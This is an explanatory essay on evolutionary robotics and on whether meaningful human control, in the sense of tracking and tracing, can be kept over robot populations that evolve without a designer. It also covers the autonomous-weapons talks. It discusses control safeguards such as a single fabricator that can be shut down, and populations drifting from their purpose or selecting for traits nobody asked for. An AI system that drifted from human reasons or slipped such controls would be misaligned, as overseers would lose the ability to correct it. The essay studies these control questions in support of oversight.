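# Meaningful human control over robots that evolve without a designer

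## How robots evolve and where people still take part

Evolutionary robotics is the design of robot bodies, their control software, or both through repeated selection, variation and inheritance. The engineer defines a space of possible robots, a method for making new ones from old ones, and a test that determines which ones leave descendants, then lets the cycle run instead of designing the robot directly. The field took shape in the 1990s, mostly in computer simulation. According to Eiben's critical review, *Real-World Robot Evolution* (2021), the vast majority of publications deal with control software for a body that never changes, and the few on evolving bodies almost all stay in simulation.

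Physical robots that evolve are still few and simple. People can ask the designer of an ordinary machine why it has its shape and why it behaves as it does. Nobody designed an evolved robot in that sense, so there may be nobody who knows. People would still like to keep meaningful human control over such a robot, which means that the system responds to human reasons and that someone can properly answer for what it does, even if nobody steers it directly. How far this is possible depends partly on which steps of the evolutionary cycle people control themselves, and this varies a good deal between existing systems.

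### One generation, step by step

A generation begins with genotypes, the digital specifications that robots inherit. In simple cases, a genotype is a short list of parts, joints and motor settings. The phenotype is the physical robot that a person or a machine builds from it. Doncieux and colleagues (2015) describe the standard loop in *Evolutionary robotics*. A program usually writes the first genotypes at random. It turns each one into a robot or a part of a robot, lets the robot act in its surroundings for a while, and computes a fitness score from its behaviour. Robots with high fitness become parents. The program changes the parents' genotypes at random (mutation) or splices two of them together (recombination), and the loop starts again with the offspring. The loop stops after a fixed number of tests, or when a robot is good enough.

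That loop is enough to evolve a controller, the software that drives a robot's body, when the body stays the same. It works less well when bodies evolve too. Mutation and recombination change body and controller at random, so two parents whose controllers suit their bodies can have a child with a leg that its inherited controller cannot operate. Even if the child's body is excellent, the robot falls over and scores badly.

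Eiben's answer is the Triangle of Life, a life cycle that includes a learning period. Its three stages begin when a robot's genotype is created and end when the robot produces a new genotype. The first stage is morphogenesis, the construction of the body, which Eiben considers the hardest technically. During infancy, the body stays the same while the robot tries one controller after another, practising skills such as walking, avoiding obstacles or gripping. Infancy ends with an examination that determines the robot's fitness score. A robot that passes becomes fertile, meaning that it may serve as a parent, and one that fails leaves the system. In the last stage, maturity, the robot does its work, tries to survive, and reproduces.

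Learning also saves a lot of time, because a controller is only code. In a rough calculation, Eiben assumes that it takes twelve hours to manufacture a body, ten seconds to install a new controller, and one minute to test it. Making and testing a thousand new robots with one production facility would then take about 501 days, while installing and testing a thousand new controllers on one robot would take less than a day.

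*Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026) compared evolution with and without learning in simulated populations of 200 modular robots. The robots had to travel as far forward as possible over rough ground in 30 seconds. In one condition every new robot had 30 attempts at improving its inherited controller, and in the other it had none. In the runs where the best robots survived from one generation to the next, the learners reached an average score of 12.77 after 166 generations, and the non-learners reached 8.81. Part of that difference came from non-learners that had good bodies but poor controllers. When the researchers gave the non-learners a learning phase at the end, their score rose to 11.10.

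The advantage of learning mostly disappears when measured in tests instead of generations, since the learners used thirty times as many tests per robot. Evolution without learning caught up after about 2,500 generations. In a simulator, running more generations is a fair trade for fewer tests per robot. In hardware, 2,500 generations of 200 robots would require half a million bodies, and a single facility would need almost 700 years to make them at Eiben's twelve hours each. The 166 generations with learning would still take about 45 years. These build times largely explain why so little evolution has happened outside computers.

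Designers of systems that evolve physical robots check a genotype before they spend material on building it. Eiben describes two such filters. Manufacturability is whether the available machinery can build the body, and viability is whether the robot could operate once built, which it could not do without a battery or a motor, for example. People choose these filters and also decide when a newborn robot may reproduce, and both choices affect what evolves. In the Triangle of Life, an untested robot may not reproduce, which protects the population from poor genes. Eiben also reports a scheme in which a newborn may reproduce at once and the program may not remove it until its controller has had time to adapt to its body. This protects unusual bodies from older competitors.

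### Who selects and who builds

Eiben calls this second-order design. People construct an evolutionary system that constructs the robot, whereas in first-order design they construct the robot themselves for some application. People still choose the range of the genotype, the building machinery, the tests, the mating rules and the stopping condition, but none of these choices fixes the shape or behaviour of a particular robot.

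Evolving robots can be selected by task fitness or by their environment. Task fitness is a score people give each robot for the job they want done. In Eiben's example of robots that monitor a remote rain forest, the score could perhaps be the area a robot surveys, and people could let high scorers reproduce. Environmental selection depends on whether a robot survives in its surroundings, with no score from people. A robot that sinks in the first stream it reaches leaves no offspring, however well it would have surveyed the far bank, even if no one wrote a rule about streams.

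In the physical world, according to Eiben, environmental selection happens without anyone having to set it up, whereas somebody has to program the choice of mates or make it by hand. *Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) defines physical evolution as driven either by the environment alone or by the environment together with a task score, but not by a task score alone.

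What counts in the end is reproductive success, the number of descendants a robot actually leaves, and this can drift away from the score even where there is no environment to speak of. Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, scored simulated robots on the distance they travelled. When the two researchers spread the work over a parallel computer, they noticed a bias towards simple machines. Simple machines finished their tests sooner, and so they reproduced sooner. Nobody had asked for simplicity, and the score did not reward it. (Waiting for a whole generation to finish removes the effect, Lipson and Pollack note.)

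Eiben sorts evolving robot systems by whether people assist in selection and whether they assist in reproduction, which gives four types.

| | People assist selection | No human assistance in selection |
|---|---|---|
| **People assist reproduction** | Type 1, for example robot breeding | Type 2 |
| **No human assistance in reproduction** | Type 3 | Type 4, for example a self-running colony on another planet |

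Robot breeding resembles the way farmers breed cattle. To breed robots for the rain forest, people would set up a mock-up of it, perhaps a garden, and watch the robots and steer their evolution there. Once a robot performed well enough, they would stop the evolution and a factory would make many copies of that robot. The copies sent into the forest would not evolve further.

Eiben imagines a colony of robots that evolves continuously on a mission to make another planet habitable, where nobody knows in advance what body would suit the planet. A production facility there assembles the robots from a store of ready-made processors, motors and cameras, or makes its own raw materials from the soil and atmosphere. Robots that cannot cope with the environment do not survive. The survivors are pre-programmed to prefer mates that do the job well, so the population becomes fit for human purposes as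 well as for the planet, and adapts again if conditions change.

Eiben gives no examples of the mixed types. In Type 2, technicians might build robots from whatever genotypes the survivors produce. In Type 3, an automatic factory might build the offspring of parents that its operators pick. The table is harder to apply when a computer ranks robots by a formula people wrote. Eiben compares the breeding farm to the usual evolutionary design process, where such formulas are normal, but the colony also follows a human preference, written into the robots before launch. The difference seems to be whether anyone is still there to change the formula or stop the process. Reproduction needs human help because of the limits of present technology. No printer can produce a good motor or a logic board, so a person or a machine has to fit them.

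### The first evolved machines and the reality gap

Lipson and Pollack describe their program, GOLEM, as the first artificial evolution system connected to an automatic means of construction. The robots consisted of bars, ball joints, motors that lengthen or shorten a bar, and artificial neurons that drive the motors. They had no sensors. Evolution began with 200 empty genotypes, with no bars or neurons, and ran in simulation for 300 to 600 generations, or roughly 100,000 evaluations. Typically nothing moved for several tens of generations, because movement requires at least a working neural circuit attached to a motor. The winners had around 20 building blocks each.

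Lipson and Pollack turned three of these designs into physical machines. A program converted the bars and joints into solid parts, and a commercial 3D printer made each body in one piece in 12 to 22 hours. A person then snapped in the motors. Apart from specifying in the simulation what the printer could make, that was the only human work they reported.

All three machines moved in reality by the same mechanical principles as in simulation, but two fell well short of their simulated distances. One, a tetrahedron, covered 38.5 centimetres in simulation and, after a correction for its smaller printed size, 38.4 on the floor. Another covered 59.6 in simulation and 22.5 in reality, and the third fell from 85.1 to 23.4. Lipson and Pollack attributed the shortfall to limbs slipping on the surface, which their friction model had not captured. Three machines are a tiny sample, but the robot that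 travelled by far the furthest in simulation covered much less distance than the tetrahedron in reality.

This mismatch is called the reality gap. Doncieux and colleagues regard it as well established that solutions from simulated evolution most often do not work on the real robot, and they cite cases with walking robots and small wheeled ones. Every engineer who uses models has some version of this problem. Evolution makes it worse, because a process that tries 100,000 designs and keeps the highest scorers tends to keep designs whose high scores come from errors in the simulator.

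Researchers can correct the simulator with measurements from the physical machine. They can also add noise to whatever the simulator models badly, so that no design can rely on it. Or they can test a dozen or so controllers on the real robot during the run, learn where the simulation is trustworthy, and prefer designs from that region. Doncieux and colleagues point out that all of these remedies also change the goal, often without anyone noticing. Noise penalises designs that are fast but delicate. Preferring well-simulated behaviour rules out anything the simulator cannot represent. The resulting robot is then the best one for a slightly different goal from the one people wrote down.

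Researchers can also score each candidate on a real robot instead of in a simulator. But they can't speed up real trials, hardware wears out and breaks, and the lighting in the laboratory may affect the result. Doncieux and colleagues think a few hundred evaluations are realistic for one robot, compared with GOLEM's 100,000.

### Evolution in hardware

Watson and colleagues proposed embodied evolution in a 2002 paper as a way to get more evaluations by using many robots at once. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk describe a large number of robots that move about in a shared space, attempt some task, and carry out evaluation, selection and reproduction by and among themselves. No central program ranks the robots, and they share no common clock. Only the controller reproduces. Robots exchange control code, and new code takes over an existing body, so the number of robots stays where people set it.

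For this reason Eiben and colleagues call such systems "weakly" embodied, and reserve "strongly" embodied for evolution in which physical objects come into existence and cease to exist. A controller can be copied as fast as a radio link can send it, like any other software, while a new body needs parts, a machine to assemble them, and hours of work. In embodied evolution, people no longer select or reproduce the controllers, but they still produce all the bodies.

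Eiben describes how Long and colleagues evolved the backbones of swimming robot fish to study the evolution of vertebrates. They built every generation by hand, which took days to weeks each time and severely limited the number of generations they could run.

The "mother robot" in *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, 2015) automated most of this work. It is an industrial robot arm with a gripper and hot glue. It builds robots from wooden cubes and larger plastic cubes that each contain a motor, a battery and a wireless link. A genotype has one to five genes, and each gene is an instruction to turn the unfinished structure a certain way, pick up a given type of cube, turn it, glue it on at a given position, and run its motor with a given swing and timing. The arm carries each finished robot to a test area, where an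 overhead camera measures how far it moves in a few seconds. The robot's fitness is its speed. The best genotypes pass to the next generation unchanged, and mutation or recombination produces the rest.

The team ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots, for a total of 500 robots. Construction succeeded in about 96% of trials. Fitness rose by more than 40% in every experiment. In the experiment with the largest relative gain, the average speed of the three best robots rose from 2.8 centimetres a second in the first generation to 6.7 in the last. Scoring the robots without a simulator avoided the reality gap but made the scores noisy. Even the best genotypes, carried over unchanged, scored differently from one generation to the next.

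The construction equipment influenced which robots evolved. The arm could not hold more than 550 grams, could attach a new cube only to the topmost one, and could work only on structures that stood up by themselves at every step. A program checked new genotypes against such limits before building and rejected about 19% of mutated designs with one gene and 55% of those with three. A robot whose construction failed received a fitness of zero, so selection favored robots that were easy to assemble as well as fast. In each of the four experiments with all the limits in force, one type of body took over the population.

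People took every robot apart after its test and cleaned the glue off the cubes. In the fifth experiment, an operator also steadied robots that would otherwise have toppled during construction, and someone inspected each robot and disabled motors that might collide with another part. This help let the arm build shapes it could not have built alone. The experiment produced the widest variety of bodies and the highest final speed, 7.2 centimetres a second, but it started with an advantage because its first generation came from genotypes that had already done well.

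The mother robot tests its offspring one at a time, and a central program picks the parents. In the Robot Baby Project, robots shared a space where they could "meet and mate" to produce offspring. Eiben describes the project as a proof of concept for robot reproduction in a physical habitat. The robots were simple, and the aim was to show that the steps work together.

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project had the larger aim of producing mobile robots with complex bodies, sensors, and controllers that respond to what the sensors detect. Its main equipment is a Robot Fabricator in Bristol, intended to build robots without human help. Eiben's general plan for such a facility combines 3D printing, ready-made components, and industrial arms that assemble the parts. Eiben wants any evolving system to have only one such fabricator, partly because shutting it down would stop reproduction. Experience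 with the Bristol machine showed that building real robots constrains evolution in ways that simulations had not revealed.

In 2021 Eiben knew of two working fabricators, the one in Bristol and the mother robot, but no working training facility where new robots could spend their infancy. He expected to see both kinds of facility joined to a test ground within five to ten years, or between 2026 and 2031. Recent work on the project's platform is still some way from that. *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* (Le Goff, Smith and Hart, 2026) describes a search that evolves the shape of a chassis and the placement of up to eight wheels, sensors, limbs and castors on it. The search runs entirely in simulation and checks whether the equipment could build each design. Simulation is attractive because it is fast. The method that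 the paper extends can generate and evaluate 10,000 designs in 40 hours on 64 processors.

Eiben proposes a hybrid system to combine the advantages of simulation and hardware. It has one population in each, and the two count as a single species. Both use the same kind of genotype, so a physical robot and a virtual one can have offspring together, and the child can take either form. Good features emerge quickly in the simulated population, and genes that have worked in physical robots pass back into it. A robot can be sent elsewhere as a file, but building a physical one there still requires a factory.

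### The state of the art in 2026

The most prominent recent systems follow GOLEM's pattern more than the mother robot's, because they search for designs in simulation and then build the best ones. A paper on one of them appeared in *PNAS* in March 2026. Live Science's *AI compressed billions of years of evolution into seconds* describes its robots, which are made of identical legs, each with its own motor, battery and circuit board. A team at Northwestern University assembled the legs into the best three-, four- and five-legged forms that the computer had found. Sam Kriegman, who leads the laboratory, says in Northwestern's *evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026) that its earlier evolved robots could not sense their own bodies or coordinate themselves, and did little more than walk across a table.

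The new ones, the "legged metamachines", crossed gravel, grass, mud, sand and tree roots. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *PNAS* paper, gives the technical details. Two modules fit together in 435 ways and five in hundreds of billions, so the team compressed each design into eight numbers and searched over those. Each proposed design learned to walk from scratch in simulation. To prepare the robots for the real world, the researchers randomly varied mass, friction and other properties during training and simulated the wireless delay. The controllers then worked outdoors without further adjustment. People bolted the modules together, and the robots cannot rearrange themselves, add new modules or copy themselves.

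Yu and colleagues use the word "evolution" loosely. In the 2025 version, a method called Bayesian optimisation chose which designs to try, using a statistical estimate built from earlier results. The designs varied and were selected, but none had parents. This matters less for control than it might seem, since nobody drew these bodies either. However, the metamachines are weak evidence about how populations of physical robots behave over generations, because there has been no such population.

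In *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (September 2026), Guo, Zhang and colleagues at the same university evolved object-handling robots without assuming fingers, a palm or any other part of a hand. A body can have up to five appendages and 25 joints. An established evolutionary strategy draws genotypes from a probability distribution and shifts the distribution towards those that do best, so traits are passed on through the distribution and not from one robot to another. Each body learns its task in simulation. A program rejects designs with no room for the motors and turns the rest into models ready for printing.

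The researchers built several of the winning robots and still found a reality gap. A robot with two working appendages rotated objects at 3.66 radians a second in simulation but averaged 1.39 in reality, with objects that were new to it. Its real-world speed was nearly double the 0.74 of the best earlier design. A second robot, with four appendages, turned cubes even faster but failed with all the other test objects. A third, for picking things up, succeeded in 99% of attempts in simulation and about 80% in physical tests. A robot that pulls a cube out of a narrow pipe performed as well in reality as in simulation.

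None of the systems from 2025 and 2026 described here runs the whole evolutionary loop in hardware, with physical robots built automatically, selected for how they perform in the world and used as parents of the next generation. Guo and colleagues state that without simulation evolution "remains prohibitively expensive for all but the simplest robots". Their example of the exception is the mother robot, from research that was then eleven years old. How soon a system might close the loop in hardware, and how dangerous that would be, is disputed.

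### Robots that evolve and robots that improve themselves

In 2026, "self-evolving" usually describes one robot, or one fleet, that keeps learning on the job, which is not evolution in the sense used here. *RoboRSI* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has "robot self-evolution" in its subtitle, is a clear and well-documented example. Its robot, a wheeled base with one arm, picks up objects from the floor of a home and puts them in the right containers. The robot's abilities are stored as a library of program code. After a run, AI agents look for the earliest step that went wrong, write a correction for the part of the library responsible, check it, and release it for later runs.

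This went on for 104 physical runs and 24 hours of operation. In the earliest of the ten runs the researchers chose to show, the robot put nothing away. Later it completed whole assignments and returned to its dock, though progress was uneven, and in one later run it put away only one object. In a recorded demonstration it cleared five objects in one scene and four in another without anyone taking manual control. Staff were present throughout development. They restored the room and varied the objects before each run, confirmed each placement by eye, gave guidance and supervised safety. The code changed only between runs.

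This somewhat resembles evolution, since the agents propose changes, test them and keep the ones that pass. But each change is a repair based on a diagnosis, and the library has only one current version at any time. There is no population in which some robots leave more descendants than others, so reproductive success has no meaning for this robot. Its body also stays as the manufacturer made it. The process is closer to the infancy stage in the Triangle of Life, where a robot's control improves while its body does not change.

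Robots can, however, evolve in the full sense through their software alone. A fleet of cleaning robots would do so if its members carried rival versions of the code, varied them, and replaced the versions that did badly with copies of those that did well. This would be embodied evolution as Watson and colleagues conceived it, and it would require no factory because the bodies would already exist.

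## What meaningful human control requires when no one steers the design

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, machines that can choose and attack targets after someone launches them. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced it in 2013. The principle was that people, not computers, should control decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. In the same year, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons with indiscriminate or excessively cruel effects, decided to hold talks on autonomous weapons.

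Those talks continue, and the states have moved to other wording. The expert group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) treats the old and new phrases as interchangeable, but governments disagree about how much either requires. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that states should choose their own forms of control. Türkiye stated at the United Nations talks that the wording does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

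The expert group's final text, adopted by consensus in early September 2026, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. It no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In November the member states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

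Under the 2025 draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, and they should review any modification that significantly affects how it selects targets. In an evolving population, every generation could count as such a modification, even though no robot would have modified itself.

### Tracking and tracing

A more detailed definition comes from philosophy. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) complained that policy-makers and engineers were using the phrase without a theory of what it meant. They first ruled out two things that look like control. Someone "in the loop" may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on, and someone who makes a real difference to what a machine does may not understand what it can do.

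Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory starts from "guidance control", which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed in 1998 to explain when people are responsible for their everyday actions. Guidance control has two conditions. First, the mechanism by which someone decides has to respond to reasons. This condition can fail in someone with agoraphobia, who may see a person in the street who needs help, agree that they ought to go out, and still be unable to. Second, the mechanism has to be the agent's own. Roughly, the agent has to accept that their decisions affect others and that others may fairly blame them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and they revise both conditions to fit.

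Tracking is the requirement that a system's behaviour follow the relevant human reasons. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which depends on what a person would believe if the facts were different. Suppose a tennis fan sees Federer about to beat Nadal in the Wimbledon final, goes to make coffee, and comes back to see Federer serving for the match. The fan switches off, sure that Federer has won. But rain had interrupted play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final. Play then resumes and Federer does win. The fan's belief is true and well grounded, but it isn't knowledge, because the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

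Machines can fail in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and classified new photographs correctly. It was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Good results therefore don't establish tracking, which depends on what the system would do if the relevant facts or the relevant human reasons were different. A system under meaningful human control has to respond to both, though not perfectly, and people have to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

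The reasons can belong to designers, legislators or anyone else with a proper role, not only to the person operating the machine. A driverless car, for example, should follow the traffic rules even if its owner has a private interpretation of them. The reasons also do not have to be good. Under this account, a commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack because they know it cannot comply with the laws of war has control of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this result because they regard control as necessary for acceptable behaviour but not sufficient.

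Tracing requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person who understands the system and its moral significance. The same person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails because nobody has both the necessary knowledge and the necessary acceptance of responsibility, even though each exists somewhere in the organisation.

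Neither condition requires a person to operate the machine directly. Some writers on weapons, among them Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replied in 2016 that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work at a distance in space and time, but they doubt that present procedures give commanders enough understanding. They add that people can also gain control by changing the machine's surroundings. For example, a driverless car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control on a road with a separate cycle lane. Both points matter for evolved robots because most human influence over the finished robot is indirect.

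It is hard to build a machine to a specification such as "respond to human reasons". Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore drew four more concrete properties from the theory and illustrated them with automated vehicles and hiring software:

1. People define explicitly the morally significant situations in which the system may operate, and the system stays within them.
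2. The people and the machine have appropriate and mutually compatible representations, or working pictures, of the task and of each other.
3. The responsibility a person carries matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect the machine's actions to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The first and third properties carry over easily to evolving robots. People can define where a population may live, and a technician who assembles robots to order should not take the blame for a mating rule that only the project's leaders can change. The second is harder because nobody writes a representation of the task into an evolved controller, and the simplest controllers have none. Lipson and Pollack's evolved robots had no sensors, so people had to do all the understanding. The fourth requires a link from what a robot does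 today, through all its ancestors, to a decision a person made.

### Whose reasons the population follows

Suppose that robots surveying a rain forest disturb nesting birds, and the people in charge decide that the robots should keep away from the nests. On a breeding farm, they can make this change by choosing parent robots that keep their distance. The next generations will differ because a human reason changed, which is what tracking requires. The process is slow, however, and the robots already in the forest will go on disturbing birds until someone replaces them.

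In most evolutionary systems, a formula chooses the parents, not a person. The population then evolves towards what the formula rewards until someone rewrites it, though other factors sometimes shape it too. Lipson and Pollack noticed a bias towards simple machines that came from the timing of a parallel computer, and it would have been the same if they had wanted complicated ones. In the experiments with the mother robot, selection favoured bodies that were easy to assemble, although nobody had asked for them. These biases did no harm, but they are the same kind of failure as a classifier recognising wolves by the snow behind them.

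Environmental selection can adapt a population of robots very well to facts about its surroundings, such as the streams its members have to cross, but it responds to human reasons only by luck. The surviving robots may happen to be good surveyors, but when people start to care about the nests, their concern doesn't affect which robots survive.

People could still change the robots' surroundings. If they moved the charging points away from the nesting sites, robots that stayed near the charging points would do better and the population would probably shift. This is the same remedy as the separate cycle lane. It works as long as the robots depend on something that people can move.

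Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to follow its designers' reasons, so the founders' reasons arguably count too. Eiben's planetary colony, with its pre-programmed preference for mates that do the job well, follows human reasons, but only those its founders had at launch. Reasons that occur to people later can affect the colony only if someone can still change the preference. The preference also has to last. If robots inherit it like any other trait, mutation can weaken it, and robots that are less choosy about mates might leave more descendants.

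Tracking applies to both the finished robot and the process that produced it, and one can satisfy it without the other. A breeder may carefully select the robots that perform best in a fenced garden. But if no children ever entered the garden, the breeder could not have selected for safe behaviour around children.

### What someone has to understand

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires someone to be in a position to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects. That person doesn't have to explain why the machine has its shape or each of its parts. If they did, almost no evolved machine could meet the condition. Cattle breeders similarly understood what a bull could do to a person for thousands of years before anyone knew about genetics.

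In the simplest systems, people can put limits on a robot's effects without foreseeing its design. Brodbeck and colleagues could not have predicted which body would dominate in each experiment with the mother robot, but they knew how much the arm could lift and that every robot consisted of a few cubes and motors. That is enough to work out the worst a robot could do on a laboratory floor.

Limits on the parts available to robots tell people less about what the robots will do as those parts become more capable. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, point out that important evolutionary changes often come from existing features that take on new functions, and that the direction and size of such changes are hard to predict. A list of parts may include a camera, a gripper and a cutting tool, each of which may be harmless in its intended use. The paper gives the example of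 robots that cut up car tyres for the rubber. Tracing requires only that someone be in a position to understand such an effect, not that anyone foresaw it. A person who knew that the robots were under selection for collecting rubber, and that they could cut it, was arguably in that position. It would be much harder to say this of a behaviour that arose from several robots cooperating in a way that none of their ancestors had.

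No one person can know everything about such a project, and tracing does not require it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an airline pilot who flies with an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot has a duty to check beforehand that the cockpit will allow the right action in an emergency, but has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for most of that check. The designers have a duty to make the check possible. For evolving robots, this would mean, at the least, keeping records of genotypes and tests that a later operator can read.

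The pilot's aircraft, however, will be the same next month. What a person correctly understood about the fifth generation of a robot population may be false of the fiftieth, so somebody has to keep updating that understanding. This is easier when new robots are slow to build. At Eiben's figure of twelve hours per body, a single facility produces two robots a day, and a person could examine both. Controllers that evolve on existing bodies don't leave time for this kind of examination. Tracing is therefore harder when only the software evolves, even if the robots themselves are identical.

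### The four types compared

Across Eiben's four types of system, removing people from selection mainly weakens tracking, and removing them from reproduction mainly weakens tracing.

| | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| **Type 1:** people assist both | Strongest, because people can change which robots become parents. Weakens if the score is a poor stand-in for what they want. | Strongest, because someone handles each new robot. Weakens if breeders and users each leave the understanding to the other. |
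| **Type 2:** people assist only reproduction | Weakens first, because survival determines the parents. | Holds in part. The builders see every robot but may not know why its parents survived. |
| **Type 3:** people assist only selection | Mostly holds, as long as only the chosen robots reproduce. | Weakens first, because robots can come into use that nobody has examined. |
| **Type 4:** people assist neither | Limited to reasons that people built in at the start or can still build into the surroundings. | Leads back to the founders, whose understanding goes out of date. |

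The types overlap more than the table shows. A technician in a Type 2 system who refuses to build certain genotypes is selecting, which moves the system some way towards Type 1. A fleet whose robots exchange and select control code among themselves is Type 4 for its code, even though people still build every body. No Type 4 system yet produces its own bodies, so the last row describes a proposal.

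Eiben and colleagues are fairly hopeful that people can keep meaningful control. They adopt the tracking and tracing conditions and add a third, that people should be able to monitor how the evolution is going. Their proposed safeguards are chiefly a central facility, the only place where robots can reproduce, and simulations that forecast where the population is heading. They conclude that these safeguards satisfy the tracking condition to a significant extent, because staff could see whether the evolution was still serving human interests and stop it if it was not. Tracing needs more work because nobody yet has an adequate understanding of how such a process unfolds. Studying evolving robots might improve that understanding.

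The verdict on tracking seems generous. The safeguards let people find out whether the robots are following human reasons, but do not make the robots follow them. A population that drifts away from its purpose until someone shuts it down is not tracking human reasons. Eiben and colleagues could answer that the system includes the staff, and that robots and staff together do respond to human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account permits this, since it treats people and machines as parts of one decision-making system. But then tracking depends on whether the staff would notice a problem in time and act on it. Eiben and colleagues say that modelling the evolution of robots in the real world is currently beyond reach, though they add that weather forecasts are useful without being exact.

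Eiben and colleagues note that people can log every genotype and the whole family tree of a population. This is an advantage over biology, and it would help an investigator find the generation in which a dangerous trait first appeared. But the tracing condition requires a link to a person who understood what they were starting, and the log does not satisfy it by itself because the family tree leads only to a robot's parents and eventually to a set of random genotypes.

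### The responsibility gap

When tracing fails, there may be a responsibility gap, in which someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for doing so. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about machines that learn. People normally hold the manufacturer or the operator responsible for what a machine does. Matthias argued that this is fair only if that person has enough control, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to use them to choose between alternatives. The maker of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict everything it will do once it has learned from its surroundings. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face harms that the traditional idea of responsibility does not cover.

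Matthias compared several programming methods and found that the programmer's influence shrinks from one to the next while the environment's grows. With a conventional program, the programmer writes each instruction and can in principle look up what it does. With a neural network, the programmer still determines the architecture and the meaning of the inputs and outputs. Genetic methods, which evolve programs by variation and selection, can remove even that control, because a layer of code that no person wrote comes between the programmer and the result. Matthias was writing about software, but when a robot's body evolves as well, the programmer no longer determines the body that the code controls, and any responsibility gap extends to physical features such as the length of a leg or the position of a blade.

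One reply is that people can take responsibility for a process before they know its results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person cannot predict the outcome but chose the method knowing it was random, and so cannot blame the coin. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because of the decision to drink before driving. By the same reasoning, people who start an evolutionary process knowing that it will produce robots they cannot foresee have accepted that unpredictability and cannot use it as an excuse.

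This partly answers Matthias, who moves from "the maker could not predict this behaviour" to "the maker is not responsible for it". The coin example shows that this step is not always valid. But the person who tosses the coin knows what will follow from each result, and a drunk driver knows roughly what a car can do to a pedestrian. The reply works for an evolving population to the extent that somebody knew what kinds of harm it might do, so it depends on the understanding that tracing requires and cannot replace it.

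An organisation can't create that understanding by naming someone as responsible, either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming people who lack the corresponding knowledge and capacity is unfair and may be difficult to enforce in court. They also think a strict legal duty achieves little if the people who bear it don't feel that the machine's actions are theirs. For them, tracing is partly meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to step in before anything goes wrong.

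People design the genetic code, the mutations and the rules for combining parents, but Eiben and colleagues say it is unclear how far they can be responsible for the effects several generations later. The answer probably depends on what they agreed to. A breeder who runs ten generations in a garden, stops, and examines the winner before a factory copies it has accepted a definite responsibility. The founders of a colony that evolves without end have accepted responsibility for an open-ended series of robots, most of which will appear after the founders have left the project or died. Accepting responsibility in advance would mean little in that case unless someone took it over from them with an up-to-date understanding of the population.

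### One phrase, several ideas

Scott Robbins (2023), in *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, objects that writers use the phrase for several incompatible ideas. In the weapons debate, a system that meets Roorda's standard because a commander planned its use properly fails Asaro's if nobody decides on the individual attack. Russia can support human control and also insist that each state choose its form. For evolving robots the differences would be at least as large. A breeding farm that makes copies of its best robot would be under control by Roorda's standard, but a strict version of Asaro's would require a human decision before each risky action by each copy. If both standards count as meaningful human control, a developer who promises it need only meet the looser one.

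The best approach is to ask separately whether each condition is met, instead of debating what "meaningful human control" really means. The first question is whether the population would evolve differently if people's reasons changed. The second is whether someone understands what it may do and accepts that others will hold them to account. Both questions have answers regardless of what anyone calls the result, and a system can meet one condition without meeting the other. Human Rights Watch takes a similar position in the weapons talks, where it considers the description of the required control more important than the term.

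Robbins's objection still has some force, because the conditions leave a good deal open. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people must settle case by case whose reasons count and how closely a system has to follow them. A conservation agency and a mining company could accept the same definition of tracking and still disagree about whether the robots in a forest were under control, because each would expect the robots to follow its own reasons.

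## The case for keeping reproduction in human hands

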